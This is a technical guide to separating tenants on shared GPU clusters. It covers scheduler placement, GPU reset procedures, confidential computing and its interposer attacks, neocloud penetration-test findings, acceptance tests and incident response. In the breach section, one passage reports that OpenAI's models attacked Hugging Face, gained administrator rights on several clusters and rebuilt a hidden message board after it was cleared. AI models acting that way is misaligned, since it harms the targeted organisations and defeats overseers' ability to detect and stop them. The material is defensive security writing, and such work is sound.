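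An attacker can use **queue and usage data** to find a victim's server. By default, Slurm shows every user the names, owners and servers of everyone's jobs. Users can also request a particular server. On a cluster that shares servers, an attacker could look up the victim's server and request it by name, so the 9.5% estimate would not apply. The operator should turn on Slurm's privacy settings and remove server names from low-trust requests. Kubernetes also lets pods request a named server, so its admission policies need the same check.

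DRA has an alpha feature that reports how many devices in each pool are free. No default role includes permission to use it, and operators should not grant that permission to tenants. Even without the feature, a tenant can learn about free capacity by testing which requests start immediately. In a pool of 64 GPUs, seven well-chosen requests are enough to find the number of free GPUs, if that number stays constant and the tenant's quota is large enough. The tenant might infer from a sudden drop that a competitor has started a large training run.

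### What separate pools cost

High- and medium-trust jobs can share partitioned GPUs, so the decision table requires only two general pools, one for both of these and one for low-trust jobs. Suppose demand in each pool averages 200 GPUs with a standard deviation of 40, and the two demands are independent. An operator who sizes each pool at two standard deviations above its average needs 200 + 2 × 40 = 280 GPUs per pool, or 560 in total.

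In a single pool, busy times for one group often coincide with quiet times for the other. Average combined demand is 400 GPUs, but the standard deviation is only √(40² + 40²), or about 56.6. The pool needs 400 + 2 × 56.6, or about 513 GPUs. Separate pools need 47 more GPUs, an increase of about 9%.

The two separate pools also run short more often. If demand follows a bell curve, at least one of them is too small 4.5% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the joint pool.

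Separate pools need fewer extra GPUs when their demands rise and fall together. Wang and colleagues found that users submitted most jobs during the working day, so two pools with users in the same time zone would probably be busy at similar times. With a correlation of 0.5, a joint pool needs about 539 GPUs, and separate pools need only 21 more. If the two demands always move together, separate pools need no extra GPUs.

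Each further division is more expensive. If the operator splits the same total demand into equal and independent pools, the spare capacity grows with the square root of their number:

| Pools | GPUs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 513 |
| 2 | 560 |
| 4 | 626 |
| 8 | 720 |

An operator should therefore create a new pool only where the decision table requires one. Giving each department its own pool would cost far more than keeping one pool for untrusted code, and would usually prevent less harm.

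### Lending idle GPUs across trust levels

In the two-pool example, 160 of the 560 GPUs are idle on average. Lending recovers some of that capacity without putting both groups on the same hardware at the same time.

The operator can lend single GPUs or partitions between high- and medium-trust tenants, because the decision table allows these tenants to be neighbours. Kant lets the operator choose between shared quotas, which tenants can lend to each other, and isolated quotas, which they cannot lend. Isolated quotas limit only how much each tenant can use, so the operator still needs the rules about neighbours.

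A loan between the low-trust pool and the other pool should cover a whole server, because otherwise the borrower would run beside tenants that the table's rules don't allow beside it. Whether a trusted team lends a server to a low-trust tenant or borrows one from the low-trust pool, it ends up on hardware that a low-trust tenant has used. The operator therefore has to clear the server and check its firmware before the trusted team uses it. Servers reserved for tenants with a very high harm level should never be lent, because the damage from one mistake would outweigh the benefit of using their idle time.

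The operator also needs a way to end the loan without the borrower's cooperation. Kubernetes cannot preempt one pod that uses DRA devices to make room for another, so a higher-priority pod has to wait. The operator can instead evict the borrower's pod by tainting the GPU. This fails if the borrower's claim tolerates every taint, which is another reason for the admission policy to check claims. In Slurm, suspending the borrower's job does not free its GPUs, so the operator has to cancel or requeue the job.

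Loans across trust levels make sense only for long idle periods. In the replay of language-model traffic described earlier, lending freed each GPU for about 11.5 hours a day but required about 198 handovers, counting both directions. If clearing the hardware took more than about three and a half minutes per handover, it would use up all of that time. A server that is idle every night needs only two handovers a day, so even an hour of clearing each time would leave most of the night for the borrower.

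## Resetting GPUs between tenants and using confidential computing

A GPU passed from one tenant to another may still hold the previous tenant's data or settings, and its server may hold malicious firmware. An operator can remove most of this by following a fixed procedure at every handover. Confidential computing instead protects a tenant from the operator and from anyone who has taken over the operator's software.

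### The handover, step by step

This procedure applies when a tenant gives up a whole GPU or server.

| Step | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drain the jobs | The tenant's running work | Background processes and all data |
| 2. End all GPU contexts | The tenant's access to the GPU | Data in memory and on local drives |
| 3. Clear GPU memory and local storage | Most of the tenant's data | Data in caches, registers and the small memories inside compute units |
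| 4. Reset the GPU | Data inside the chip, and most stuck states | Firmware, and settings that survive a reset |
| 5. Check firmware and settings | Known bad versions and unsafe settings | Firmware that reports a false version |
| 6. Verify attestation | Doubt about the GPU's identity and firmware | Threats in parts that attestation does not cover |
| 7. Run a health test | Slow or faulty GPUs | Faults that appear only occasionally |
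| 8. Release the GPU | The hold on new jobs | Anything the earlier steps missed |

Clearing GPU memory is quick. An H100 can write to its memory at roughly 3 TB per second, so overwriting all 80 GB takes about 0.03 seconds. Local drives are much slower. Overwriting 30 TB at 5 GB per second takes 100 minutes, so it is better to encrypt the drives with a separate key for each tenant and destroy the key at handover.

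Operators have to overwrite GPU memory before the reset, because overwriting requires a program that runs on the GPU. An ordinary reset may not clear the memory. For confidential computing, NVIDIA (2025) advises operators not to install the GPU driver on the host, and without the driver the host cannot run a clearing program. Instead, after a confidential session ends, the GPU cannot start another until a reset has scrubbed it.

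Step 5 should cover the settings that earlier tenants may have changed or that the next tenant depends on, including ECC, the IOMMU and the NVLink partition. Attestation, in step 6, is signed evidence of a machine's current hardware, firmware and settings.

The health test should measure speed as well as errors. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that earlier programs could leave a GPU reporting 100% utilization while it ran slowly and drew extra power. In one early run, this made a 2% slowdown look like 16%. They rebooted the server between later tests.

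The procedure limits how often GPUs can move between tenants. In the earlier replay of language-model traffic, lending GPUs was worthwhile only if each handover took less than about three and a half minutes, so a ten-minute reboot each time would be too slow.

An operator who rents out MIG partitions cannot reset the GPU while other tenants are using it. The operator can delete the departing tenant's partition and create a new one, but has to rely on the driver to clear the memory.

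### LeftoverLocals

In January 2024, Sorensen and Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits reported in *LeftoverLocals* that nothing cleared local memory between programs on some GPUs. Local memory is a small, fast scratch area inside each compute unit, and a program on the affected GPUs could read what the previous program had left there.

On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a consumer card, about 5.5 MB leaked each time the victim ran work on the GPU. For a language model with seven billion parameters, this added up to about 181 MB per question, enough to reconstruct the answer accurately. The attacker had to run a GPU program on the same machine but needed no administrator rights. None of the timing attacks between MIG partitions recovered any text.

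| Vendor | Finding | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leaked | An optional mode, planned from March 2024, that clears the memory between programs and stops them from running side by side |
| Apple | Leaked | Fixed in the A17 and M3 chips, but some older devices were still leaking at disclosure |
| Qualcomm | Leaked | A firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | Leaked | A driver update in December 2023 |
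| NVIDIA, Intel and Arm | No leak found | None needed |

Wang and Oswald write in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) that GPUs have historically lacked CPUs' safeguards against leftover data. AMD said its new mode would be off by default, so operators of AMD GPUs should check whether their GPUs need it and whether it is on.

A reset at handover would have removed this data, but tenants who take turns on a GPU can switch hundreds of times a second with no reset in between. Only the driver or the hardware can clear the data at those switches.

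### Firmware that survives a reset

Resetting a GPU does not affect the rest of the server. The part that most needs checking is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when it is switched off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and wrote working exploits for nine of them. An attacker who controls a BMC can keep hidden access to the server even after the operator resets the GPUs and reinstalls the operating system.

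The GPU's firmware is better protected than that of the BMC, network cards and drives. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that these GPUs load only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and that the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset. Operators should therefore concentrate on the other components, especially after a bare-metal tenant. Since malicious firmware can report a false version number, reinstalling a known good copy is safer than checking the version. Ideally, the operator does this through a connection that the suspect firmware does not control.

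In October 2026, the firmware security vendor Eclypsium demonstrated how compromised infrastructure could change a model's answers. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes the work as a partnership with NVIDIA. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that the researchers remotely altered the model's weights in two demonstrations. One raised the model's estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, the model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would not notice it.

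NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. Eclypsium used NVIDIA's platform but said the problem was not unique to it. The demonstration concerns what an attacker can do once the infrastructure is compromised, and it doesn't establish how easily an ordinary tenant could compromise it. The headline of Lyngaas (2026), *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, could wrongly suggest that any chatbot is easy to alter this way.

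An operator who checks only a model's file on disk will miss changes an attacker makes only to the copy in memory. Reloading the model from a signed copy removes such changes, provided the attacker no longer controls the server.

### How confidential computing works on a GPU

Normally, a server's administrator can read everything in a tenant's virtual machine. Confidential computing prevents this by making the processor encrypt the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. NVIDIA extended the protection to GPUs with Hopper. A confidential job starts like this:

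1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and restarts it.
2. The operator starts an encrypted virtual machine and assigns the GPU to it by passthrough.
3. The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret session key.
4. The tenant's verification software requests attestation evidence from both the CPU and the GPU, and compares it with reference values for approved hardware and software.
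5. If everything matches, a key server outside the machine sends the virtual machine the key to the tenant's encrypted model.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the model and sends it to the GPU over the protected path.
7. When the job ends, the hardware destroys the session keys.

**The protected path** in step 6 is necessary because the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory. The driver encrypts the data with the session key and puts it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both sides can reach. The GPU then copies the data and decrypts it. Anyone on the host who reads the buffer will find only encrypted data. Each message also carries a tag that exposes changes, and both sides count messages so that an attacker cannot resend an old one. Blackwell GPUs can avoid the bounce buffer by encrypting the PCIe link directly, if the CPU, firmware and driver support it.

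The GPU's evidence depends on a secret that NVIDIA builds into each chip. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce the key that signs its report. A chain of five certificates links that key to NVIDIA, and the verifier asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them. The tenant must therefore still trust NVIDIA, as well as the CPU's maker.

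Tenants should check the attestation evidence, not just whether the GPU appears ready. NVIDIA (2025) warned in its August release notes that a GPU also appears ready in developer mode, which opens its performance counters. A GPU in that mode fails attestation. Attestation can also fail for harmless reasons. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently disabling a faulty memory channel, which changes the measurements, and it warned that this could cause attestation to fail with some r550 drivers. An operator should hold back a GPU that fails, but should not assume that someone has tampered with it.

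According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts neither its memory nor its NVLink traffic, while Blackwell encrypts both. An attacker cannot easily attach a probe to the H100's unencrypted memory, though, because the HBM sits inside the GPU's package.

| Mode | GPUs in one virtual machine | CPU–GPU traffic | NVLink traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper or Blackwell, single GPU | One | Encrypted | None |
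| Hopper, several GPUs | All eight in the server | Encrypted | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell, several GPUs | Up to eight | Encrypted | Encrypted |

### Whom it protects, and from what

| Threat | Does confidential computing help? |
|---|---|
| An administrator reads a tenant's memory | Yes |
| An attacker takes over the hypervisor through another tenant | Yes, because the hypervisor has no key to the protected memory |
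| Someone on the host alters a model's weights in memory | Yes |
| A neighbour measures delays in shared hardware | Not by itself |
| Someone shuts down the virtual machine or its network | No |
| A bug in the tenant's own server mixes up users' data | No |
| Someone attaches a device to the server's memory | Not reliably |

Confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters and restricts some precise timers, which makes timing attacks harder. But Asad and Grunseid could still time their programs with another clock on the GPU. Tenants in the current confidential modes are safe from timing leaks on the chip mainly because each has a whole GPU. These tenants may still share a host memory controller, where Song and colleagues found a leak between separate GPUs.

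NVIDIA does not intend the system to prevent denial of service by the operator, who can unplug a server even if its data is encrypted.

Confidential computing also hides what a hostile tenant is doing. The operator can still monitor the GPU's health, but cannot inspect the tenant's workload or use detailed activity counters to look for attacks. A low-trust tenant therefore still needs the usual limits on its network access and placement.

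### Whether it works with MIG

According to its documentation, NVIDIA does not yet support combining confidential computing with MIG. NVIDIA's early material on the H100 presented the combination as an official configuration, but Gu and colleagues found that the company had released drivers only for whole GPUs, with single-GPU support in February 2024 and multi-GPU support in February 2025. An undated reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *MIG + Confidential Computing* says, "Regardless of advertising, MIG + CC is not currently supported."

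NVIDIA's operations guide from late 2025 lists both MIG and MPS as unsupported with confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container system, which uses 2026 software, list only whole-GPU passthrough. Tenants therefore have to choose between MIG and confidential computing, although NVIDIA advises using both to protect sensitive work.

According to the same release notes, all the GPUs on a server must be in confidential mode, so ordinary and confidential tenants cannot share a server. A tenant who needs several GPUs in one virtual machine must also take all the GPUs on the server. The five small jobs from the earlier example would need five GPUs, and only other confidential tenants could use the remaining three. If one of the jobs needed two GPUs, it would occupy all eight, and the other four jobs would need another server.

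### What it costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads with and without confidential computing on a server with eight B200s.

| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with tuned software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Inference with poorly suited software or settings | 30–40% |

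With confidential computing turned on, calculations on the GPU run at almost full speed. The delays come from communication, especially kernel launches, because the CPU sends each launch command over an encrypted channel. This adds about 12 microseconds to a launch that normally takes 3.5.

In a test that imitated a language model, producing each token took 181 launches. Confidential computing made each step take 2.4 times as long, raising it from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. At 12 microseconds each, the launches account for about 2,200 of the extra 3,700 microseconds. Recording the launches in advance and submitting them together as a CUDA graph cut the slowdown to 4%. A tenant who measures a 30% penalty should therefore check whether its software is the cause before giving up on confidential computing.

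Confidential computing slows training more than inference because GPUs constantly exchange data over encrypted NVLink during training. A three-week training run would take two to three days longer. The figures cover a single server. Larger jobs are also limited because NVIDIA's confidential modes do not support GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards read GPU memory directly. Frontier training runs, which involve some of the most valuable secrets on a cluster, depend heavily on fast links between servers, so confidential computing currently suits inference much better.

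Loading a model is also slower. Encrypted transfers between the CPU and one GPU reach about 10 GB per second, so a 100 GB model takes at least ten seconds. Extra CPU threads do not raise this rate, but each GPU has its own encrypted connection. The measurements exclude the time needed for attestation and for starting the virtual machine, which matters most for short jobs.

### Attacks on confidential computing

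The main hardware attacks of 2025 and 2026 targeted the CPU's memory, which the GPU's protection depends on. They used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) built a device for less than $1,000 that records encrypted traffic between the CPU and DDR5, the memory in current servers. The CPU always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, and the researchers used the resulting patterns to recover secret keys, including keys that sign attestation evidence. With those keys, they could make an unprotected machine look protected and pass off an ordinary GPU job as a confidential one without breaking the GPU itself.

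Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA said that physical controls reduce the risk.

*DDRop*, which researchers disclosed in September 2026, is cheaper and more active. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used $159 worth of parts to make selected writes to memory disappear. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the CPU does not notice that it is out of date. The attack affects Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, and the researchers demonstrated two serious consequences on TDX:

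- **Reading a victim's memory.** They corrupted the setting that keeps a protected virtual machine out of debug mode. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. The hypervisor could then read the victim's memory, and the victim's attestation status did not change.
- **Forging attestation.** They started their own virtual machine with a backdoor and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a trusted one. It then passed attestation.

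TDX has a stronger memory-integrity mode that would prevent the first attack but not the second. Neither demonstration involved a GPU, but the NVIDIA driver and its session key are inside the protected virtual machine, so an attacker who can read that machine's memory could probably also decrypt its traffic with the GPU.

DDRop requires control of the host's software and one brief visit to install the board, after which the attacker can work remotely. De Meulemeester and colleagues list dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders among the ways to get physical access. Outside tenants rarely have such access, but the cloud provider does, and confidential computing is supposed to protect tenants from the provider.

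It is hard to tell whether NVIDIA's position on physical attacks covers these devices. Nertney and Mandakolathur's paper lists stopping interposers on PCIe and DDR memory from leaking data as a goal, under "basic physical attacks", but it excludes "sophisticated" ones. A $159 board is hard to classify as sophisticated when anyone can build it from published designs.

The network connection is another weak point. Before sending data, a client can use attested TLS, a form of encrypted connection, to check that it has reached a genuine protected machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which an attacker silently diverted the connection so that the client checked a genuine server but encrypted its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying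 the evidence that a machine is genuine to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Affected systems included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

Attestation verifies what software a machine is running, but not where the machine is or who can open its case. Tenants can partly reduce this risk by accepting evidence only from machines that the provider has registered in advance, which makes it harder for an attacker to substitute a machine elsewhere. Registration does not stop insiders who can reach the registered machines, so the provider also needs locked racks, two people present whenever someone opens a server, and an inspection of the memory slots after every delivery and repair.

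## Testing whether the separation holds

One wrong setting can break the separation between workloads, even when the operator has chosen every boundary well. In August 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that its testers had repeatedly reached other customers' data at commercial GPU clouds, mostly through old software and simple configuration mistakes.

### What testers reached at GPU clouds

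*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) covers 32 clusters from 25 providers, tested between April and July. A neocloud is a cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs. The testers logged in as customers, compared the installed software with versions that have known flaws, and looked for wrong settings. They found no new vulnerabilities and did not need any, because known flaws were enough. Some of the flaws they used had been public for more than three years.

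| Failure | What the testers could reach | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants shared Kubernetes servers and control software | Another tenant's workload, where they could run code | One provider |
| A monitoring key worked for all tenants | Every tenant's logs and metrics | One provider |
| The default InfiniBand partition was still active | Names and addresses of 532 endpoints, including other customers' | One provider |
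| Servers belonged to both a private and the default InfiniBand partition | A list of 80 machines | One provider |
| The NVIDIA Container Toolkit was out of date | Root on the virtual machine that hosted the container | Several providers |
| A tenant's server had an open link to its DPU | The processor that enforces the tenant's network limits | At least one server |

The first failure was the most serious. The provider used vCluster, software that gives each tenant its own Kubernetes control plane, but it ran different tenants' containers on the same servers. Its software was more than two years old, its network did not block traffic between tenants by default, and the program that starts containers on each server had a public internet address. The testers saw three possible ways into other tenants and built one in an afternoon. They used it only against a second tenant the provider had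 set up for them. One of the neighbouring customers sold access to AI models, so the flaw also exposed people who had never dealt with the provider.

vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) accepts this account and explains that a separate control plane does not stop a container escape on a shared server. The company helped the provider review its design, so it has some direct knowledge of the case. It also sells tools for the arrangement it recommends, in which each tenant has its own servers.

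The container escapes did less damage because those providers ran each container inside a virtual machine. The testers did not try to break out of the virtual machines.

Nanos and colleagues gave providers 90 days to fix each problem, and no deadline expired. The provider with the monitoring flaw, whose customers included banks and a national intelligence agency, patched it within a week. The provider with shared servers took months, mainly updating vCluster and following the vendor's advice. The testers confirmed some repairs themselves but had only the provider's written assurance for others. For the InfiniBand failures, NVIDIA now offers security profiles that set the partition and management keys automatically and keep checking them.

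These results show that an ordinary customer could cross the boundaries at working GPU clouds, but not how often that is possible. The article names no provider in the cases above and does not count how many of the 25 had each failure. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) puts the whole market at 323 providers, so the tests covered about 8% of it, and the sample was not random. Providers supplied the clusters for a public rating, which gave them a reason to prepare carefully, but one blamed a missing InfiniBand key on the rush to hand over a cluster that was not ready for production. At least one of the InfiniBand findings appears to date from November 2025, before the main tests.

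SemiAnalysis sells research and consulting to the industry it rates, and striking findings help promote both. When providers responded slowly or argued, it told their customers and investors about the problems. That probably sped up repairs, but it also gave providers a reason to settle disputes quietly even if a finding was wrong. SemiAnalysis could make the work much more useful by publishing how many providers failed each check, without naming any of them.

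### An acceptance test

An operator can run similar checks before opening a cluster, and a customer can run most of them on the first day with the provider's permission. The tester should own both tenants used in the checks, A and B, so that a successful attack exposes nobody else. If another customer's data appears, the tester should stop and report it, as Nanos and colleagues did when they saw the 532 endpoints.

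| Boundary | Check | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | From A, list and try to open every GPU, drive and DPU link | A can open only the devices assigned to it, and has no link to the DPU's processor |
| Metrics | With A's key, query the data store directly for B's records | The store returns nothing about B |
| Networks | From A, list InfiniBand endpoints and try to connect to B | A sees and reaches only its own machines and approved shared services |
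| Management interfaces | From A, try to connect to BMCs, switches and other tenants' Kubernetes controls | Every attempt fails before a login prompt appears |
| Faults | Crash a GPU program in A while B runs a job with a known answer | B finishes without a restart and gets the right answer |
| Leftover data | Fill A's GPU memory and drives with a known pattern, hand the hardware over, and search from B | B finds no trace of the pattern |
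| Placement | Submit jobs that break each placement rule | The scheduler rejects them or leaves them waiting, even when no permitted GPU is free |
| Software | Compare the running driver, toolkit and firmware with current security notices | Nothing is older than the fixed version |

The network check needs a control, because a failed connection does not prove isolation. At the provider where testers could list 80 machines, a standard InfiniBand test failed even between their own four servers. Someone who ran only that test against a neighbour might have concluded that the partition was working. The tester should first confirm that A's own machines can communicate, then use several tools to look for B.

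The crash test should include both an out-of-bounds memory access and an illegal instruction, since NVIDIA's newer MPS partitions may contain the fault from one but not the other. Ordinary MPS will fail this test, so an operator should not use it to share a GPU between separate customers.

One clean handover is weak evidence that the next will be clean. If 30 handovers in a row leave no data behind, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.095)^30 is about 0.05. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more at the same confidence takes 299 clean handovers in a row. An operator who moves GPUs often should therefore automate this check and run it at every handover. The check covers only the memory that B can allocate, so it does not replace the reset or the firmware checks.

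The tester should fill the permitted pool before the placement check, so that any fallback rule takes effect. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* applies the same idea to confidential computing. Its tests include an altered virtual machine image and a GPU that is not in confidential mode, and every one must end in a refusal.

A customer can write many of these conditions into a contract. NVIDIA (2026) sets this requirement for AI clouds: "One tenant shall not be accessible to or observable by another tenant". It also requires providers to clear GPU memory, erase drives and restore known good firmware between tenants. NVIDIA has a test suite for these requirements, but providers assess themselves where no clear test exists, so customers should ask which results came from a test.

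A passing result applies only to the environment tested. On Microsoft's Azure, Nanos and colleagues found recent enough container software in one Kubernetes environment, but the NVIDIA driver was too old in the Slurm and Kubernetes environment they tested. The overall ClusterMAX rating can't replace these tests because it ranks providers against their peers on ten criteria, only one of which is security, according to SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works*. The operator should repeat the relevant checks after every driver update, repair or network change.

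### What to monitor between tests

A rising count of ECC errors can come from a failing card or a Rowhammer attacker. The card is the likelier cause if the errors stay with it as tenants change. If they follow a tenant from card to card, the operator should stop placing that tenant beside others and investigate.

**GPU error codes.** Besides the codes for crashes, NVIDIA's Xid codes include 48 for a double-bit memory error, 63 and 64 for retired pages or remapped rows, 110 for a security fault and 137 for an NVLink privilege error. The last two deserve attention from security engineers as well as hardware engineers, although neither proves an attack. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* has separate columns of recommended actions for tenants, who often see an error before the operator does.

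**Unexpected co-residency.** A program can compare the running jobs with the placement rules every few minutes and raise an alert for any forbidden pair. It should check which devices each job has opened, because the scheduler's records won't show when a job has opened a GPU it wasn't assigned.

**Driver versions.** Only a few of the providers that Nanos and colleagues tested tracked security notices automatically. Most of the others patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer, so a flaw could go unpatched for weeks after its fix came out.

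Tenants need metrics on their own jobs, but the system that provides them can also leak other tenants' data. At the provider with the shared key, the dashboard hid other tenants' data, but the key it used could read everything, including project names, GPU activity and the number of requests to model servers. Anyone with that key could look up much of what a timing attack has to infer.

CNCF's *Whose GPUs are these, anyway?* (2026), by two Adobe engineers, describes a safer design for Prometheus, the monitoring database behind many Kubernetes dashboards. A proxy checks who is making each query and applies a filter for that tenant's namespace below the query language, so the query cannot remove it. The system can also copy each tenant's metrics into a separate store. Limiting the copy to the tenant's own namespace reduced one store from about 10,000 series of measurements to 300.

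Filtering metrics by tenant works only if each measurement covers a single tenant. Last9's *GPU at 80%. But which pod?* quotes user reports that, under time-slicing, NVIDIA's metrics exporter gives every pod on a GPU identical values. A tenant checking its own utilization would then also see its neighbours' activity. An operator should hide whole-GPU metrics from tenants that share a GPU through time-slicing until it has checked whether this happens on its own cluster.

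Monitoring will miss most timing leaks because the attacks look like ordinary work. It may also be too slow. NVIDIA asks providers to deliver nearly all required records within 120 seconds, but even the slowest covert channel measured between GPUs can send a 256-bit key in 13 seconds. A lack of alerts is therefore no evidence that two tenants can safely share a GPU.

### The first hours of a suspected breach

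In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the timeline from Nanos and colleagues, the models went from running code on worker machines to having administrator rights on several Kubernetes clusters in 13 hours. An operator may therefore have less than a day before a breach of one workload leads to control of several clusters.

1. **Find who shared each boundary.** The placement log shows which tenants used the same GPU, server or link domain as the suspected job.
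2. **Isolate the hardware.** Stop new jobs from starting there, and cut the affected servers off from the network and from other tenants' NVLink partitions. Leave them powered on, and do not move their jobs elsewhere, because a compromised job could carry the attacker along.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the logs to another system and save the virtual machines' memory where possible. The normal handover procedure must wait, since it would erase the evidence along with the data.
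4. **Rotate keys.** Replace every password and access key that the affected jobs or servers could read, starting with any that control the cluster. Do this from a clean machine, or the attacker may read the new keys as well.
5. **Notify the tenants.** NVIDIA requires its cloud partners to do so within 24 hours for a confirmed or high-severity compromise and within 72 hours for other incidents.

Closing one route may not be enough. OpenAI patched the flaws its models had been using and cleared their hidden message board on 4 July, but the models had built another board by 8 July. The operator should keep affected servers isolated until it has rebuilt them, even if the suspicious activity stops.

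Some tenants have customers of their own, whom the operator cannot contact directly. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) note in *Cybersecurity Monday* that a breach at the inference company Fireworks also affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. The notice to a reseller should contain enough detail, including times and the services involved, for the reseller to work out which customers to warn.

### Querying the placement log

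Suppose the suspect is tenant M, whose job ran on server 7, GPU 2, partition 1, from 09:00 to 12:00. Servers 7 and 8 are in the same NVLink rack, and server 30 is in another. The log contains six other jobs:

| Tenant | Server | GPU | Start | End | What it shared with M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2, partition 2 | 08:00 | 10:00 | The GPU |
| B | 7 | 2, partition 1 | 12:10 | 15:00 | The partition, after M |
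| C | 7 | 4 | 11:00 | 14:00 | The server |
| D | 8 | 1 | 07:00 | Still running | The rack |
| E | 30 | 2 | 09:00 | 12:00 | Only the control plane |
| F | 7 | 2, partition 1 | 06:00 | 08:50 | The partition, before M |

Two jobs overlapped if each started before the other ended. This query finds everyone who overlapped with M in the rack:

```sql
SELECT tenant FROM placements
WHERE server IN (7, 8) AND tenant <> 'M'
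  AND start_time < '12:00'
  AND (end_time > '09:00' OR end_time IS NULL);
```

The query returns A, C and D. Without the last condition, it would leave out D, the only one of the six jobs still running, because a running job has no end time yet.

The query also leaves out B and F because they never ran at the same time as M. M might have read data that F left behind, or left something that affected B. A second search should therefore find the jobs that ran immediately before and after M on the same partition.

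The answer changes if M took over the server, because an attacker with root could have stayed after the job ended. If the operator took server 7 offline at 18:00, the query should use 18:00 instead of 12:00, which returns A, B, C and D. If M reached the control plane, E is also at risk and the operator can no longer use the log to narrow the list. The operator should start with the widest window the evidence allows and shorten it later.

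Many operators may not have the records for this. The node data that NVIDIA requires from its partners includes the account and creation time, but not the end time, GPU or partition. NVIDIA also requires audit logs to be kept for only 30 days, though evidence about an incident must be kept for at least 12 months. If nobody notices a breach for six weeks, the logs needed to investigate it may already have been deleted.

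Keeping placement records for a year takes little storage. If each of the 5,600 partitions in the earlier cluster runs ten jobs a day and each record takes 200 bytes, the total is about 4 GB. An attacker who controls the scheduler could alter its log, so the operator should copy each record to a separate system as soon as a job starts or ends.
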